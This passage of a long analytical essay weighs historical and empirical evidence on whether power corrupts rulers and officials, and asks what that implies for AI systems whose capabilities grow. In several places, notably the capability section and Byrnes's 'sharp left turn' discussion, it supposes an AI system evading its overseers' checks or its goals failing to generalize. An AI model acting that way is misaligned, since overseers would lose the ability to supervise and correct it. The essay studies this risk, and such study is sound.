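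The Ibrahim Prize gives a gloomier figure, but it measures something else. Mo Ibrahim, a Sudanese telecoms billionaire, created the prize for former African heads of state or government, and it pays $5 million over ten years. The committee found no winner in 12 of the 18 annual rounds from 2007 to 2024. The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2025) announced the latest round without a winner, the fourth in a row.

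To win the Ibrahim Prize, a former African leader must have won a democratic election, served only the constitutional term, left office within the past three years and shown exceptional leadership (Mo Ibrahim Foundation, 2020). Leaving office on time is not enough, and in some years very few people can be considered. A year without a winner therefore doesn't show that African leaders are unwilling to give up power, though newspapers often treat it that way.

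According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the prize is also meant to relieve the money worries that lead some leaders to cling to power. It is therefore intended as the kind of "better offer" that the third part of the test excludes. But a president can't count on winning it, so it probably explains few departures.

### Dictators who let democracy in

Treisman's study covers rulers with fewer constraints. Some theories hold that dictators share power on purpose, for example to head off a revolution or to persuade citizens to fight a war. Treisman examined 270 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015 and asked whether the ruler had chosen democracy, could not have prevented it, or had brought it about through a mistake. He counts a choice as a mistake if it served the ruler's aims less well than another available option.

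Treisman attributes 74% of democratizations to mistakes and 23% to deliberate choice, averaged over eight definitions of the term. In the other 3%, the ruler fell without making a clear mistake. *Democracy by Mistake*, an essay version of the study in Asterisk, mentions a president of Ecuador forced out by mass protests and strikes during the Great Depression.

Most of the mistakes involved overconfidence or bad judgement. Argentina's generals started a war over the Falkland Islands and lost. Augusto Pinochet of Chile called a referendum in 1988 because he was certain he would win.

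Even the 23% figure does not measure generosity. In two thirds of the deliberate cases, rulers acted for reasons such as foreign occupation or international pressure. Other rulers wanted to prevent a revolution or win votes for their party. These motives are often reasonable, but few pass the third part of the test.

Treisman's method may also undercount restraint, because he classifies a whole episode as a mistake if a mistake contributed at any stage. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, chose Juan Carlos as his heir and expected him to preserve the regime. Juan Carlos instead helped to dismantle it and gave up most of the power he had inherited. Treisman counts Spain only as a mistake because Franco misjudged his heir, even though the king gave up power deliberately.

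Errors are also easy to see in hindsight, because any ruler who lost power will seem to have done something wrong. Treisman had an assistant reclassify 14 episodes without seeing his results, and the assistant agreed on all 12 that he had attributed to mistakes. But the assistant used the same sources and also knew how each episode ended. The study includes only countries that became more democratic, so it can't show what proportion of dictators ever give up power.

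### Missing cases and false ones

Historians undercount restraint because it leaves little evidence. A general who considers a coup and drops the idea has good reason to keep quiet about it. Even public refusals are easy to overlook. In 2008 supporters of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, wanted to change the constitution so that he could run for a third term, and he refused. In the term-limit data he looks the same as any other president who left on schedule.

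In another paper, Treisman finds that reformist autocrats usually either democratize or lose power fairly quickly, so few of those who rule for decades are reformers. People who judge dictators by the famous long-serving ones will therefore miss most of those who were willing to relax their control.

Other errors make restraint look more common than it is. Pinochet left the presidency in 1990 after losing his referendum, and his admirers credit him with respecting the result. But other members of the junta said he had demanded emergency powers on the night of the vote and they had refused. Boris Yeltsin resigned as Russia's president on the last day of 1999 and asked the country to forgive him. That same day, his successor, Vladimir Putin, signed a decree protecting Yeltsin from prosecution.

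A president may also leave because he expects to return. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians are more willing to obey a term limit if it forces them out only temporarily. Such a president looks restrained when he leaves office, and it may take years to find out whether he was.

Honours are also an unreliable guide to who has held back or given up power. Africanews' *President Issoufou Mamadou* (2021) contrasts Niger's Mahamadou Issoufou, who won the Ibrahim Prize shortly before stepping down at the end of his second term, with Alassane Ouattara of Ivory Coast, who pushed through constitutional changes so that he could run for a third. Ouattara won the African Peace Prize in 2025. Africanews' *Chad’s Déby wins 2026 African Peace Prize* (2026) reports that the next winner was President Mahamat Idriss Déby of Chad, which had recently abolished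 presidential term limits.

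## Does power change people, reveal them, or go to the wrong ones?

A president who plunders his country may have become greedy in office, or he may have been greedy for years without the chance to act on it. Perhaps greedy people are better at becoming president. All three explanations fit the same plunder, so a list of bad rulers can't show which is true.

Two further explanations don't depend on the ruler's greed. He may have to steal to pay the people who keep him in office, or he may not know how much harm he does because everyone around him is afraid to tell him. The five explanations make different predictions:

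| Explanation | What happens | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Value change | Power makes a person care less about others | Conduct worsens even where penalties stay the same, and may stay bad after the person loses power |
| Revelation | Power removes penalties that held a person back | Conduct worsens once the penalties go and improves if they return |
| Selection | People who would abuse power are likelier to seek and win it | The powerful were different beforehand, and leaders picked at random behave like anyone else |
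| The demands of keeping power | A ruler has to reward or frighten certain people to stay in office | Kind and cruel rulers in the same position act much alike |
| Bad information | Flatterers and frightened subordinates hide the harm | Rulers make mistakes that hurt themselves too |

### The arithmetic of a theft

Suppose an official could take something worth 100 to him, at a cost of 300 to other people. He cares about their losses a little, and counts each unit at 0.2. He also expects a penalty of 100. Taking it is then worth

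*100 − (0.2 × 300) − 100 = −60*

and he leaves it alone. If he gains enough power to escape the penalty, the sum becomes 100 − 60 = +40, and he takes it. His conduct has flipped, but his values have stayed exactly where they were.

While the penalty is in place, any official who gives some weight to other people's losses refrains from stealing, so one who weights them at 0.01 has the same clean record as one who weights them at 0.9. Once the penalty is removed, officials with a weight below one third steal, while those above it still refrain. Good conduct under a strong penalty is therefore almost no guide to conduct without one.

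Now suppose an official starts with a weight of 0.5. He does not steal even when nobody can punish him, since 100 − 150 = −50. If power lowers his weight to 0.2, his total rises to +40, the same as the first man's. To tell the two apart, an observer needs to know what each did earlier, when he could have stolen safely.

An official who still gives other people's losses a weight of 0.5 might also steal. If his supporters would throw him out for refusing, and he values his office at 80, the sum is −50 + 80 = +30. If instead his aides tell him that other people will lose only 100, the sum is 100 − (0.5 × 100) = +50.

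Selection doesn't require anyone's sums to change. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 would abuse power, and they are six times as likely as the rest to win it. If 1% of the 900 others reach power, that makes nine of them, alongside six of the 100 abusers. Six out of fifteen is 40%. In general, if a share *s* of people would abuse power and they are *k* times as likely to win it, their share among the powerful is

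*sk / (sk + 1 − s)*

So a population that is 90% decent can end up with rulers who are only 60% decent, although nobody changed.

### The price of staying in office

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues ask why leaders who bring peace and prosperity lose office while others who preside over corruption, war and misery keep it. They argue that a leader's survival depends on the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate that keeps him in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the adult citizens and the winning coalition is roughly a majority of the voters. Under a military junta, they may be the officer corps and a few generals.

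A leader can please the people who keep him in power with public goods, such as roads and courts, or with rewards that only they get. Suppose he has 1,000 units to spend, and roads would give every citizen a benefit worth 5. If he depends on 20 generals, he can pay each of them 50, so they prefer the money. If he depends on 2,000 people, he can pay each of them only half a unit, so they prefer the roads. A leader with the same values would therefore govern well in one country and corruptly in the other.

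The size of the selectorate affects what supporters risk by deserting. If the 20 generals come from an officer corps of 2,000, one who backs a rival has only about a 1% chance of a place in the new coalition. He will put up with a lot before he deserts, so the ruler can keep more of the money. A kind man who took over this junta and spent the money on roads might soon lose his job to someone who paid the generals. According to an Independent Institute review of the book, autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders.

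The theory is hard to test because countries with large winning coalitions also tend to have free newspapers, independent courts and much else. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the original statistics suffer from omitted variable bias, so some of the effects attributed to coalition size may have other causes. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues published a new test in the same year.

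*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) presents a more recent version of the theory that covers time in office. It finds that the longer leaders stay, the fewer public goods and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of rewards that goes to private benefits such as opportunities for corruption. These changes are smaller than the differences between leaders with large and small coalitions. The model predicts the decline from leaders' incentives, so a ruler could govern this way without coming to care less about his people.

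King Leopold II ruled Belgium as a constitutional monarch, and during his reign parliament extended the vote and restricted child labour. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, where his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and murder to make people collect rubber. Corruption of his values by power can hardly explain the difference, because he ruled both countries at the same time.

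The need to keep power doesn't explain Leopold's conduct in the Congo very well either, since he kept much of the profit for himself. It seems more likely that power revealed what he was already like. He may also have cared much less about the suffering of Africans than about that of Belgians, in which case he would have treated the two peoples differently even under similar rules.

### What rulers don't hear

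In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma. People who fear a ruler praise him whether they support him or not, so he can't tell his friends from people who are waiting for a chance to remove him. The more power he has to punish dissent, the less he can learn from praise. He can try to buy real loyalty by overpaying the groups he depends on, but that is expensive, and he still can't be sure he has paid enough.

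Bad information explains blunders better than it explains theft. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

But rulers often cause their own ignorance. When China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the Great Leap in the summer of 1959, Mao Zedong dismissed him and pressed on. Mao may not have known how many people were dying, but his treatment of Peng had shown other officials that it was dangerous to tell him.

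### Election winners and runners-up in India

Comparing politicians with ordinary citizens mixes the effects of office with the effects of selection, because politicians wanted power and most citizens didn't. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) compares Indian state politicians with the candidates they had just beaten. Candidates must declare their assets, so the declarations of those who run in two elections show how much their wealth changed in between.

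Winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster than those of runners-up. Over a five-year term, that would leave a winner perhaps 15 to 25% richer than an equally wealthy runner-up. The difference also appeared in close elections, and was larger in more corrupt states and among politicians who became ministers. The political scientist Rikhil Bhavnani separately estimated the difference at 4 to 6%, according to ADR, an Indian group that campaigns for electoral reform.

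Both candidates wanted office enough to campaign for it, so differences between people who seek office and people who don't can't explain this gap. Something about holding office made the winners richer. The declarations can't show whether office changed them or only gave them opportunities, some of which may have been legal. Politicians can also leave assets off the form, which would make the true gap larger.

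Chaudhary and Yuan (2021), in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments*, studied senior Indian civil servants, whose salaries are fixed. After officials moved to an important ministry with influence over policy, their assets grew 10% a year faster. Because the study follows the same officials before and after the move, a greedy temperament can't explain the increase by itself, though it could contribute if greedy officials timed their transfers for when they had the most to gain.

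Selection still affects who governs India. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019), in *Financial disclosure and political selection*, found that incumbents became 13 percentage points more likely to leave after the disclosure rules came in, and that those who stayed were more likely to win. More incumbents also left in elections held after November 2016, when the government abruptly cancelled most of the country's banknotes by value, which threatened anyone hoarding undeclared cash. If the politicians who left had the most to hide, the disclosure rules changed who wanted the job.

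### Brazilian mayors in their last term

Brazilian mayors may serve only two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) uses these audits to compare 270 first-term mayors, who could run again, with 206 second-term mayors, who could not.

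The auditors found at least one corrupt act in 79% of the municipalities. The town of Itapetinga issued 16 calls for bids to supply school lunches, and 12 of them drew a single bid. Officials had posted each call only an hour before the deadline, and the one firm that replied in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

Corruption involved 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan explain the difference with a model in which every mayor is either honest or corrupt and never changes. A corrupt first-term mayor who could steal an amount *r* behaves honestly if

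*r ≤ δ(μ + E)*

Here *μ* is what he expects to steal in a second term, *E* is the pleasure of holding office, and *δ* discounts both because he has to wait for them. In his second term he has no re-election to lose, so he steals whatever he can. This is a case of power revealing a person, because he was already willing to steal and the threat of being voted out had restrained him in his first term.

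The model also shows how little voters learn from a good first term. Suppose half of all mayors are honest, and corrupt ones behave well 80% of the time while they want re-election. The chance that a well-behaved mayor is honest is then

*0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 56%*

which is barely better than the 50% the voters started with.

Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways, and Ferraz and Finan checked several of them. Winning twice may take political skill, and skilful politicians may also be better at stealing. But second-term mayors were still more corrupt, by 4 percentage points, when compared only with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election. In races that the sitting mayor narrowly won or lost, the difference was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical model, though not every estimate was statistically significant.

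Having more time to learn how to steal does not seem to be the main reason second-term mayors were more corrupt. First-term mayors who had served as mayor in an earlier period also had experience, but they were 3.8 points less corrupt than second-term mayors. The difference between terms was also small where there was a local public prosecutor, who could still punish a mayor after the voters no longer could.

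The strongest evidence that power reveals people comes from violations that voters were unlikely to notice or care about, such as running a bidding contest with too few firms when the town still got what it paid for. First-term mayors committed about as many of these as second-term mayors, so first-term mayors seem to have behaved better only where it could win them votes. If four years in power had made mayors care less about the public, these violations should also have increased in the second term. However, many of them, such as serving expired school lunches, enriched nobody, so they are a weak test of greed.

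Ferraz and Finan concede that they can't entirely rule out learning, but penalties clearly matter. The same mechanism may explain part of the Italian evidence on mayors' tenure, since a re-elected Italian mayor was often in his last permitted term as well. Still, the prospect of re-election reduced the share that Brazil's corrupt mayors stole by only about a quarter.

### Leaders chosen by lot

If power does harm mainly because the wrong people seek and win it, choosing leaders at random should help. Athens chose its magistrates this way, and Venice combined lotteries with votes to choose its doge. From 1718 the University of Basel made the final choice of each new professor by lot, to stop powerful families from filling the posts.

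*Inspecting the emperor's clothes* (1998), by Alexander Haslam and colleagues, supports random selection as a way to improve group performance. Groups worked on a survival exercise under a leader who was drawn at random, chosen by the group, or picked for having the best score on a leadership questionnaire. Groups with random leaders did better, although their members thought they were less effective. The researchers suggest that leaders who win their position on merit may assert their superiority and weaken the group's sense of shared identity. But the experiments didn't test whether random selection reduces abuse of power, and a leader can abuse power in a group that performs well.

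*How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) did measure abuse. The researchers put 864 students into groups of six and gave each group a leader. Depending on the group, the leader was the best scorer on a general-knowledge test, a member drawn by lot, or one drawn by lot from the three best scorers. Each leader then divided money in a version of the Swiss game. The leader could give everyone 210 points, keep 220 and leave each follower 190, keep 270 and leave each 130, or keep 370 and leave each 10.

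Berger and colleagues expected competition to go to the heads of overconfident leaders, meaning those who overestimated their own test scores. They report how many of these leaders chose one of the two most selfish options, and their regression figures imply the numbers for everyone else:

| Who became leader | Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | Other leaders who chose selfishly | All leaders who chose selfishly |
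|---|---|---|---|
| The best scorer | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| One of the top three, by lot | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Anyone, by lot | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

The lottery among the top three seems to have restrained the overconfident leaders, as predicted. But the other leaders behaved worse under it, so behavior overall hardly changed. Berger and colleagues did not predict this reversal and leave it to later research. With about 20 people in each group, either pattern could be largely due to chance. On this evidence, an organization that adopted the Basel method would get less selfishness from some leaders and apparently more from others.

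The best scorers might take more because everyone thinks they have earned it. To test this, Berger and colleagues told 168 other students how the leaders had got the job and how well they had scored, then asked what division would be right. Only 4 of the 56 who judged the best scorers chose either of the selfish options, so the overconfident winners were taking more than almost all of their judges thought they deserved.

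Neither experiment really tests whether power goes to the wrong people. Berger and colleagues say they did not examine whether competition puts too many overconfident people in charge, and the students had volunteered for an experiment, not sought power. A proper test would let people decide whether to seek power, then compare those who did with leaders drawn from everyone else.

The studies that chose leaders by lot show that selection can't be the whole explanation. The original Swiss experiment also picked its leaders at random, and many of them still enriched themselves at their followers' expense.

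### Who wants power?

Ajeya Cotra, in *Does power corrupt?*, suspects that "the corrupt gain power" is a more robust pattern than "power corrupts". Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange who was convicted of fraud in 2023. She thinks he was the same ruthless gambler before he made his billions and after he lost them. She argues that most people at the very top wanted power badly enough to sacrifice both decency and their own comfort for it.

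Cotra admits that it is hard to tell. She also describes how power could corrupt someone who started out well. People who want favours distort what he knows, he gets used to a certain way of living, and he may have to do harm to gain power and keep it. A reader adds that someone who stays silent to protect his influence can always tell himself that a better time to use it will come. Cotra's preference for selection is a reasonable guess, but her only evidence is one man's example and a general impression.

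If power corrupts, a good person should avoid it, but if corrupt people tend to gain power, Cotra argues that a good person should seek it to make up for them.

Another reader objects that selection also counts against trusting oneself. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance that he would use power for evil. If being evil would make him much more likely to win power, then the chance that he is evil, given that he has won, might be 30 to 50%. Under the selection formula, those figures mean the evil version of him is about four to nine times as likely to win.

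The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't follow that he should stay out. If someone will hold the office anyway, the alternative to him is another winner of the same process, who is just as likely to be an abuser. So, on average, a candidate who knows nothing special about himself does neither good nor harm by running.

The objection is stronger when the power wouldn't otherwise exist, as with a new fortune. In the earlier example, nine decent people gained power for every six abusers. At that ratio, seeking such power does more harm than good if an abuser does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a decent person does good.

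The political scientist Brian Klaas combines the two explanations in his book *Corruptible* (2021). According to The Art of Manliness' *How Power Corrupts*, he thinks corrupt people are more likely to seek power and that power also makes people worse. He points to the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, traits that draw people towards positions of control, even in a homeowners' association. Klaas also thinks the way an organization presents a job affects who applies. In the book he contrasts a police recruitment video from a small town in Georgia, full of military equipment, with a friendly and humorous one from New Zealand.

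If Klaas is right, the two effects would be very hard to separate by looking only at people in power. Suppose selection produces nine decent rulers and six abusers, as before, and power then corrupts three of the nine. Nine of the fifteen rulers, or 60%, are now abusers. An observer who knew only that figure might conclude that power had corrupted all nine, when six were abusers before they gained power.

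### Which explanations bear on the thesis?

The thesis is about whether good aims carry over to new situations. Selection, the tendency of power to go to the wrong people, has no direct bearing on it. If most bad rulers were already people who would abuse power, then most of them did not have good aims that failed when they took office.

What a ruler does to keep power is mostly evidence about the office. If he has to pay 20 generals, he faces the same pressure whatever he was like before, and so would his replacement. But if he would rather kill people than resign, that is evidence about him too. What a ruler does because of bad information is evidence about his beliefs, since a man who cares as much as ever about the hungry can still starve them if he thinks the granaries are full.

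That leaves value change and revelation. Under value change, a person really had good aims, and power wore them away. Under revelation, his aims were never as good as his conduct, and he behaved well only while he faced penalties for behaving badly. In both cases his earlier behaviour was a poor guide to what he would do with power, as the argument's second premise claims.

The evidence that power reveals people's values is better and more direct than the evidence that it changes them. The Brazilian mayors stole more when voters could no longer punish them, but there was no such difference for violations that voters had never punished. Rustichini and Villeval found that people's stated principles shifted, but only in small games about dividing money, and no similar study compares rulers' stated principles from before and after they governed.

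## Is gaining power the same kind of change as gaining capability?

When a man becomes president, he gains an army and a treasury, and far fewer people can stop him, but he has the same mind as the day before. The thesis concerns a system whose own understanding and skill grow. Even conclusive evidence that power ruins people might therefore reveal little about the effects of that growth.

Gaining power and gaining capability overlap, because a system can gain power by becoming more capable. A system that understands its overseers' checks well enough can get around them, and one that can invent things has more options. Gaining power does much less to make a system more capable.

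An official who considers a theft weighs his gain against other people's losses and the likely penalty. Power can remove the penalty or enlarge the gain. Greater understanding can do that too, but it can also change what he weighs, such as whose losses he considers and what he counts as a loss.

| What changes | For a new ruler | For a system that grows more capable | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
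| Supervision | Much weaker | Weaker if it can evade its overseers | Swiss leaders, Brazilian mayors, dictators |
| Options | More | More, including ones it invents | Swiss leaders, lottery winners |
| Circumstances | Often unfamiliar | Unfamiliar | Colonists, policemen at Józefów, shipwrecks |
| Skill and knowledge | A little greater | Much greater | Schooling, growing up |
| Concepts | Mostly the same | New ones, repeatedly | Growing up, the history of ideas |

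The last two rows matter most for the thesis, but the careers of rulers provide little evidence about them. Officials learn on the job, and Italian mayors may have needed time to learn which builders they could trust, but learning how to rig an auction does not give a mayor a new way of understanding the world.

### New concepts and new options

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the change in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. If you lock mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, he says, they will come out knowing more mathematics. They think of new ideas, discard those that don't make sense, build on the rest, and repeat the process, and nothing obvious limits how far it can take them. An AI system that could do this in every field would keep acquiring new concepts and options, so its makers could not have tested how it would respond to them.

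Byrnes thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training and instead uses a story about a designer called Ev. Ev designs the human brain a hundred thousand years ago, with drives such as a taste for sweet food and a wish to explore. She tests her humans in Africa, where the drives lead them to survive and have children, as she intended. When she comes back in 2025, their brains are essentially the same, but they drink Coca-Cola, explore imaginary landscapes in video games, and take Ozempic to suppress the hunger she gave them.

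In this story, humanity's capability grew enormously without any change in the individual brain. Byrnes points out that Ev is fictional, so anyone can make up what she wanted and therefore whether she should be pleased. He claims only that she would be surprised. He also thinks that people's most cherished values still centre on other people, partly because technology can't yet satisfy social instincts very well without them.

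Byrnes then sets out both sides of the dispute about AI. Optimists such as Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope point out that people generally find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. In the same way, a system with a robust motive to be helpful or obedient could apply it to situations far beyond anything its makers understood. Pessimists ask whether the motive would stay robust as the system's concepts and options kept changing.

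He considers three grounds for optimism:

- People might stay involved at every step and say what they want as each discovery comes up. Byrnes agrees that people use AI this way now, but he doesn't expect it to last.
- The system might use its inventiveness only on the task it has, and never on finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. He thinks this is neither safe by default nor hopeless.
- The makers might do better than Ev by building the goal they want directly into the system. He considers this possible, but he knows of no historical precedent that would show whether such a goal would last.

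Byrnes leans towards pessimism but is unsure. In early 2025, he thought that no publicly available model could do this kind of open-ended learning to any significant degree, and that the good behaviour of those models therefore couldn't settle the matter.

### Goals that rest on concepts

One reader replied to Byrnes that human drives generalize badly because they respond to simple sensations. DNA has room to specify a liking for sweetness, but not a concern for nutrition. Concepts apply much more widely, and well-educated adults who have thought carefully about their goals express them as concepts, such as human flourishing. The reader therefore thinks most modern people's goals would generalize well to new powers, and that developers should give AI systems conceptual goals too.

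This is a good reason to expect a concept to keep applying in new circumstances, but what it covers may change. Robespierre still wanted liberty for citizens while he narrowed the group he counted as citizens. Las Casas, by contrast, extended his principles from Indians to Africans. Each man could have said that his principles had not changed.

### Wei Dai and the creatures in the game

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, argued in 2018 that human values may share a weakness with machine learning systems, which often fail on cases unlike the examples they learned from. People formed their moral instincts in a fairly narrow range of situations, and Dai sees no reason to expect those instincts to work outside it. He worries that even well-meaning AI systems could give people power so quickly, or put them in such strange situations, that their values would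 no longer apply or would give more or less random answers.

In his example, you own an extremely powerful computer and discover that apparently sentient artificial creatures have evolved by accident inside a game you are playing. May you switch the game off? Does it matter if you save the game first, even if you never intend to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Leaving the computer on forever isn't a safe choice either, because if the creatures don't matter, you may be wasting resources that could do a lot of good.

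A player who gives the wrong answer may care about others as much as he ever did but not know whether the creatures are among them. This is quite different from corruption, since he need not be selfish, and nobody has tempted him or released him from supervision.

Dai suggested that moral reflection helps keep people safe. Another reader thought that reflection can instead be the danger, and that gut feelings protect against it. A grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and the gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong stops a person from acting on it. Dai replied that gut feelings come from the same narrow range of situations, so they are no use for questions like the one about the game. He later suggested that instinct and reasoning should check each other, but conceded that both can go wrong in the same direction, and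 that a person who is certain enough of one may ignore the other.

History gives some support to each of them. Robespierre argued himself into accepting the death penalty despite abhorring it, as Dai's critic would expect. But horror did not stop most of the policemen at Józefów, and Las Casas gave up his workers after reflecting on a biblical passage, not after seeing a massacre.

Another researcher in the discussion thought the comparison with machine learning was too pessimistic. An image classifier can fail on a picture almost identical to ones it has handled correctly, whereas human reasoning has coped well with a world very different from the one it evolved in. That is true, but much of this success has been in understanding and controlling the world. Optimists and pessimists both expect a capable mind to be good at that, but they disagree about whether its values will generalize as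 well.

### How stable are adult values?

Byrnes compares the changes he has in mind to how a person's goals change over decades. Psychologists have measured this, though rarely over long periods. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* mentions only two earlier studies that followed people's values through much of adulthood.

One of them, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. The participants, aged 16 to 84 at the start, rated the importance of nine kinds of values, such as benevolence, security, achievement and power.

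For each value, the researchers ranked everyone by how much they cared about it at the beginning and end of the twelve years, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that the first ranking did not help predict the last. The average correlation across the values was 0.44.

The longer-term correlation of 0.44 probably understates how stable people's values were. The correlation was already down to 0.53 after only one year. People's values probably don't change much in a year, so most of the shortfall from 1 must be noise in how they answer questionnaires. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives 0.83, a rough estimate of how stable the underlying values were.

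Power, meaning how much a person values status and control over others, had the lowest correlation of any value over both twelve years (0.38) and one year (0.45). Dividing the twelve-year correlation by the one-year correlation gives 0.84, so the wish for power seems to be about as stable as other values but harder to measure.

The youngest participants, in their teens and twenties at the start, changed the most. Their average correlation was 0.34, compared with 0.47 among baby-boomers. They came to value benevolence slightly more and power less. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) likewise found in two long German studies that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before.

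Young adults' values may shift because they are learning a great deal, but they are also leaving home, finding jobs and having children. People's capabilities grow most in childhood and adolescence, and Leijen and colleagues cite evidence that children's values become more stable as they get older. People can apparently form lasting values while their capabilities grow. But parents and teachers are correcting them during those years, and most children can't do much damage.

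### Does schooling change values?

Extra schooling is a cleaner test, because it raises capability and governments have sometimes imposed it on people who would otherwise have left school. According to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease*, a meta-analysis of more than 600,000 people found that each additional year of education raised IQ by about one to five points. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* breaks this down into 5.2 points for starting school a year earlier, 2.1 for an extra year of basic schooling and 1.2 for a year of higher education. The last figure comes from a weaker research design and may be too high.

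Graduates' values also differ from other people's, but that doesn't show that university changed them. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, used British surveys that had followed families since the 1990s. On a five-point scale of support for gender equality, graduates scored 0.43 higher than non-graduates. When she compared graduates with their own siblings, who had grown up in the same household, the gap fell to 0.05. The same comparison reversed the gap on environmental concern, from 0.37 to 0.12 in the other direction.

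Simon concludes that a degree has a small effect on attitudes, and argues that her sibling estimates would have been statistically significant in a larger sample. That assumes the estimates would have stayed the same. The margin of error on the 0.05 estimate runs from about −0.08 to 0.18, so university may have had no effect on views about gender or a modest one. Most of the original gap clearly came from something else.

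School reforms allow a better comparison, because a law that raises the school-leaving age affects everyone born after a certain date, whatever their family is like. West German states extended compulsory schooling from eight years to nine at different times between 1949 and 1969. *Does Education Affect Attitudes Towards Immigration?* (Margaryan, Paul and Siedler, 2018) found that the extra year made people about six percentage points less likely to be very concerned about immigration, a reduction of a fifth. The effect was slightly larger for the adult children of women who had the extra year.

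Results elsewhere are mostly similar. *Education and Anti-Immigration Attitudes* (Cavaille and Marshall, 2018) studied six reforms in five countries and also found that extra schooling reduced opposition to immigration. *Parental Effect of Higher Education on Attitudes Towards Immigrants* mentions one exception, Norway, where researchers found no significant effect.

The German and Norwegian reforms each appear to have changed either attitudes or ability, but not both. Germany's extra year of schooling changed attitudes, but *Life-cycle health effects of compulsory schooling* reports that it had no effect on cognitive ability later in life. In Norway, which raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, attitudes apparently stayed the same, but each extra year added an average of 3.7 points to men's IQ at about 19, according to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General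 Cognitive Ability*.

The pattern suggests that when schooling does change people's attitudes, greater ability isn't the reason, though two countries can't establish a rule and the Norwegian IQ figures cover only men. Margaryan and her colleagues think the Germans became more trusting. Schools also teach tolerance directly, and some pupils may only learn which opinions are acceptable to express.

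Attitudes to immigration are not a close measure of basic concern for other people, which matters more for the thesis. *Education and social preferences* (Yang, 2022) used education reforms in 15 European countries and found that more education increased women's preference for equality but had no significant effect on their altruism. The reforms changed men's schooling too little to test the effects on men.

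Nothing in these studies suggests that people become less decent as they become more capable. But the gains in capability were small. Someone who gains a few IQ points is still well within the ordinary human range and has roughly the same options as their neighbours. The thesis is about systems that might go far beyond that range, where a motive that easily survives an extra year of school could still fail.

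### A thousand rulers, one species

When Simon calculated her margins of error, she did not treat siblings as independent cases, because they resemble each other more than strangers do. All humans are related in a similar way, since they share one biology and their cultures have borrowed from each other for thousands of years. A thousand corrupt rulers may therefore be plenty of evidence about humans without being a thousand independent tests of minds in general.

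Statisticians have a standard formula for this problem. If *n* cases resemble each other with correlation *ρ*, they are worth about as much as

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent ones. With a thousand rulers and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about ten. Nobody knows the right value of *ρ* here, because working it out would require other kinds of minds to compare with ours.

Suppose that either 80% or 20% of all possible kinds of mind lose their good aims when they gain power, and that someone considers the two figures equally likely. He then learns that humans are a kind that does. This is four times as likely if the higher figure is correct (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), so his confidence in that figure should rise from 50% to 80%.

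Now he reads the biographies of ten tyrants. If he counted each one as a new test, the ratio would be 4¹⁰, and he would put the odds at more than a million to one. But he already knew about humans, and every tyrant is human, so each biography is equally likely on both views and he should stay at 80%. In reality he should be less than 80% confident, because some people with great power kept their good aims, and humans don't fall neatly into either category.

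Nero and Xuanzong came from different cultures and had nothing to do with each other, so if both really got worse, the peculiarities of Rome can't be the whole explanation. The Moriori and the people who invaded their islands had common ancestors but opposite rules about killing, and each side followed its own rules. Upbringing can therefore produce very different conduct in people with nearly the same biology. A trained AI system would be a new kind of case, though not a fully independent one if it had learned from human writing.

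## Would a trained system share the causes of human corruption?

A trained AI system has no ancestors who left more children by abusing power. If that ancestry is the reason power corrupts people, Nero and Mugabe are poor guides to how an AI system would behave. But people may also abuse power because it is useful for almost any purpose, or because nobody can punish them any more, and both of those causes could apply to an AI system.

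### An evolved appetite

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI and is one of the best-known people to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In October 2008 he offered an evolutionary explanation of why power corrupts. A man who used power to take many wives and give his children more of the meat would have left more descendants. But he would have been unlikely to become chief if he announced this plan, and people aren't perfect liars. So natural selection could have favoured young men who honestly believed that the old chiefs were corrupt and that the tribe needed new ones. Once such a man won, he would enjoy power, feel he deserved his rewards, and start to resemble the chief he had overthrown.

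On this account, the young rebel's good intentions are real and he has no secret plan, but he also has a capacity to enjoy power that nothing has yet triggered. The account therefore falls somewhere between value change and revelation.

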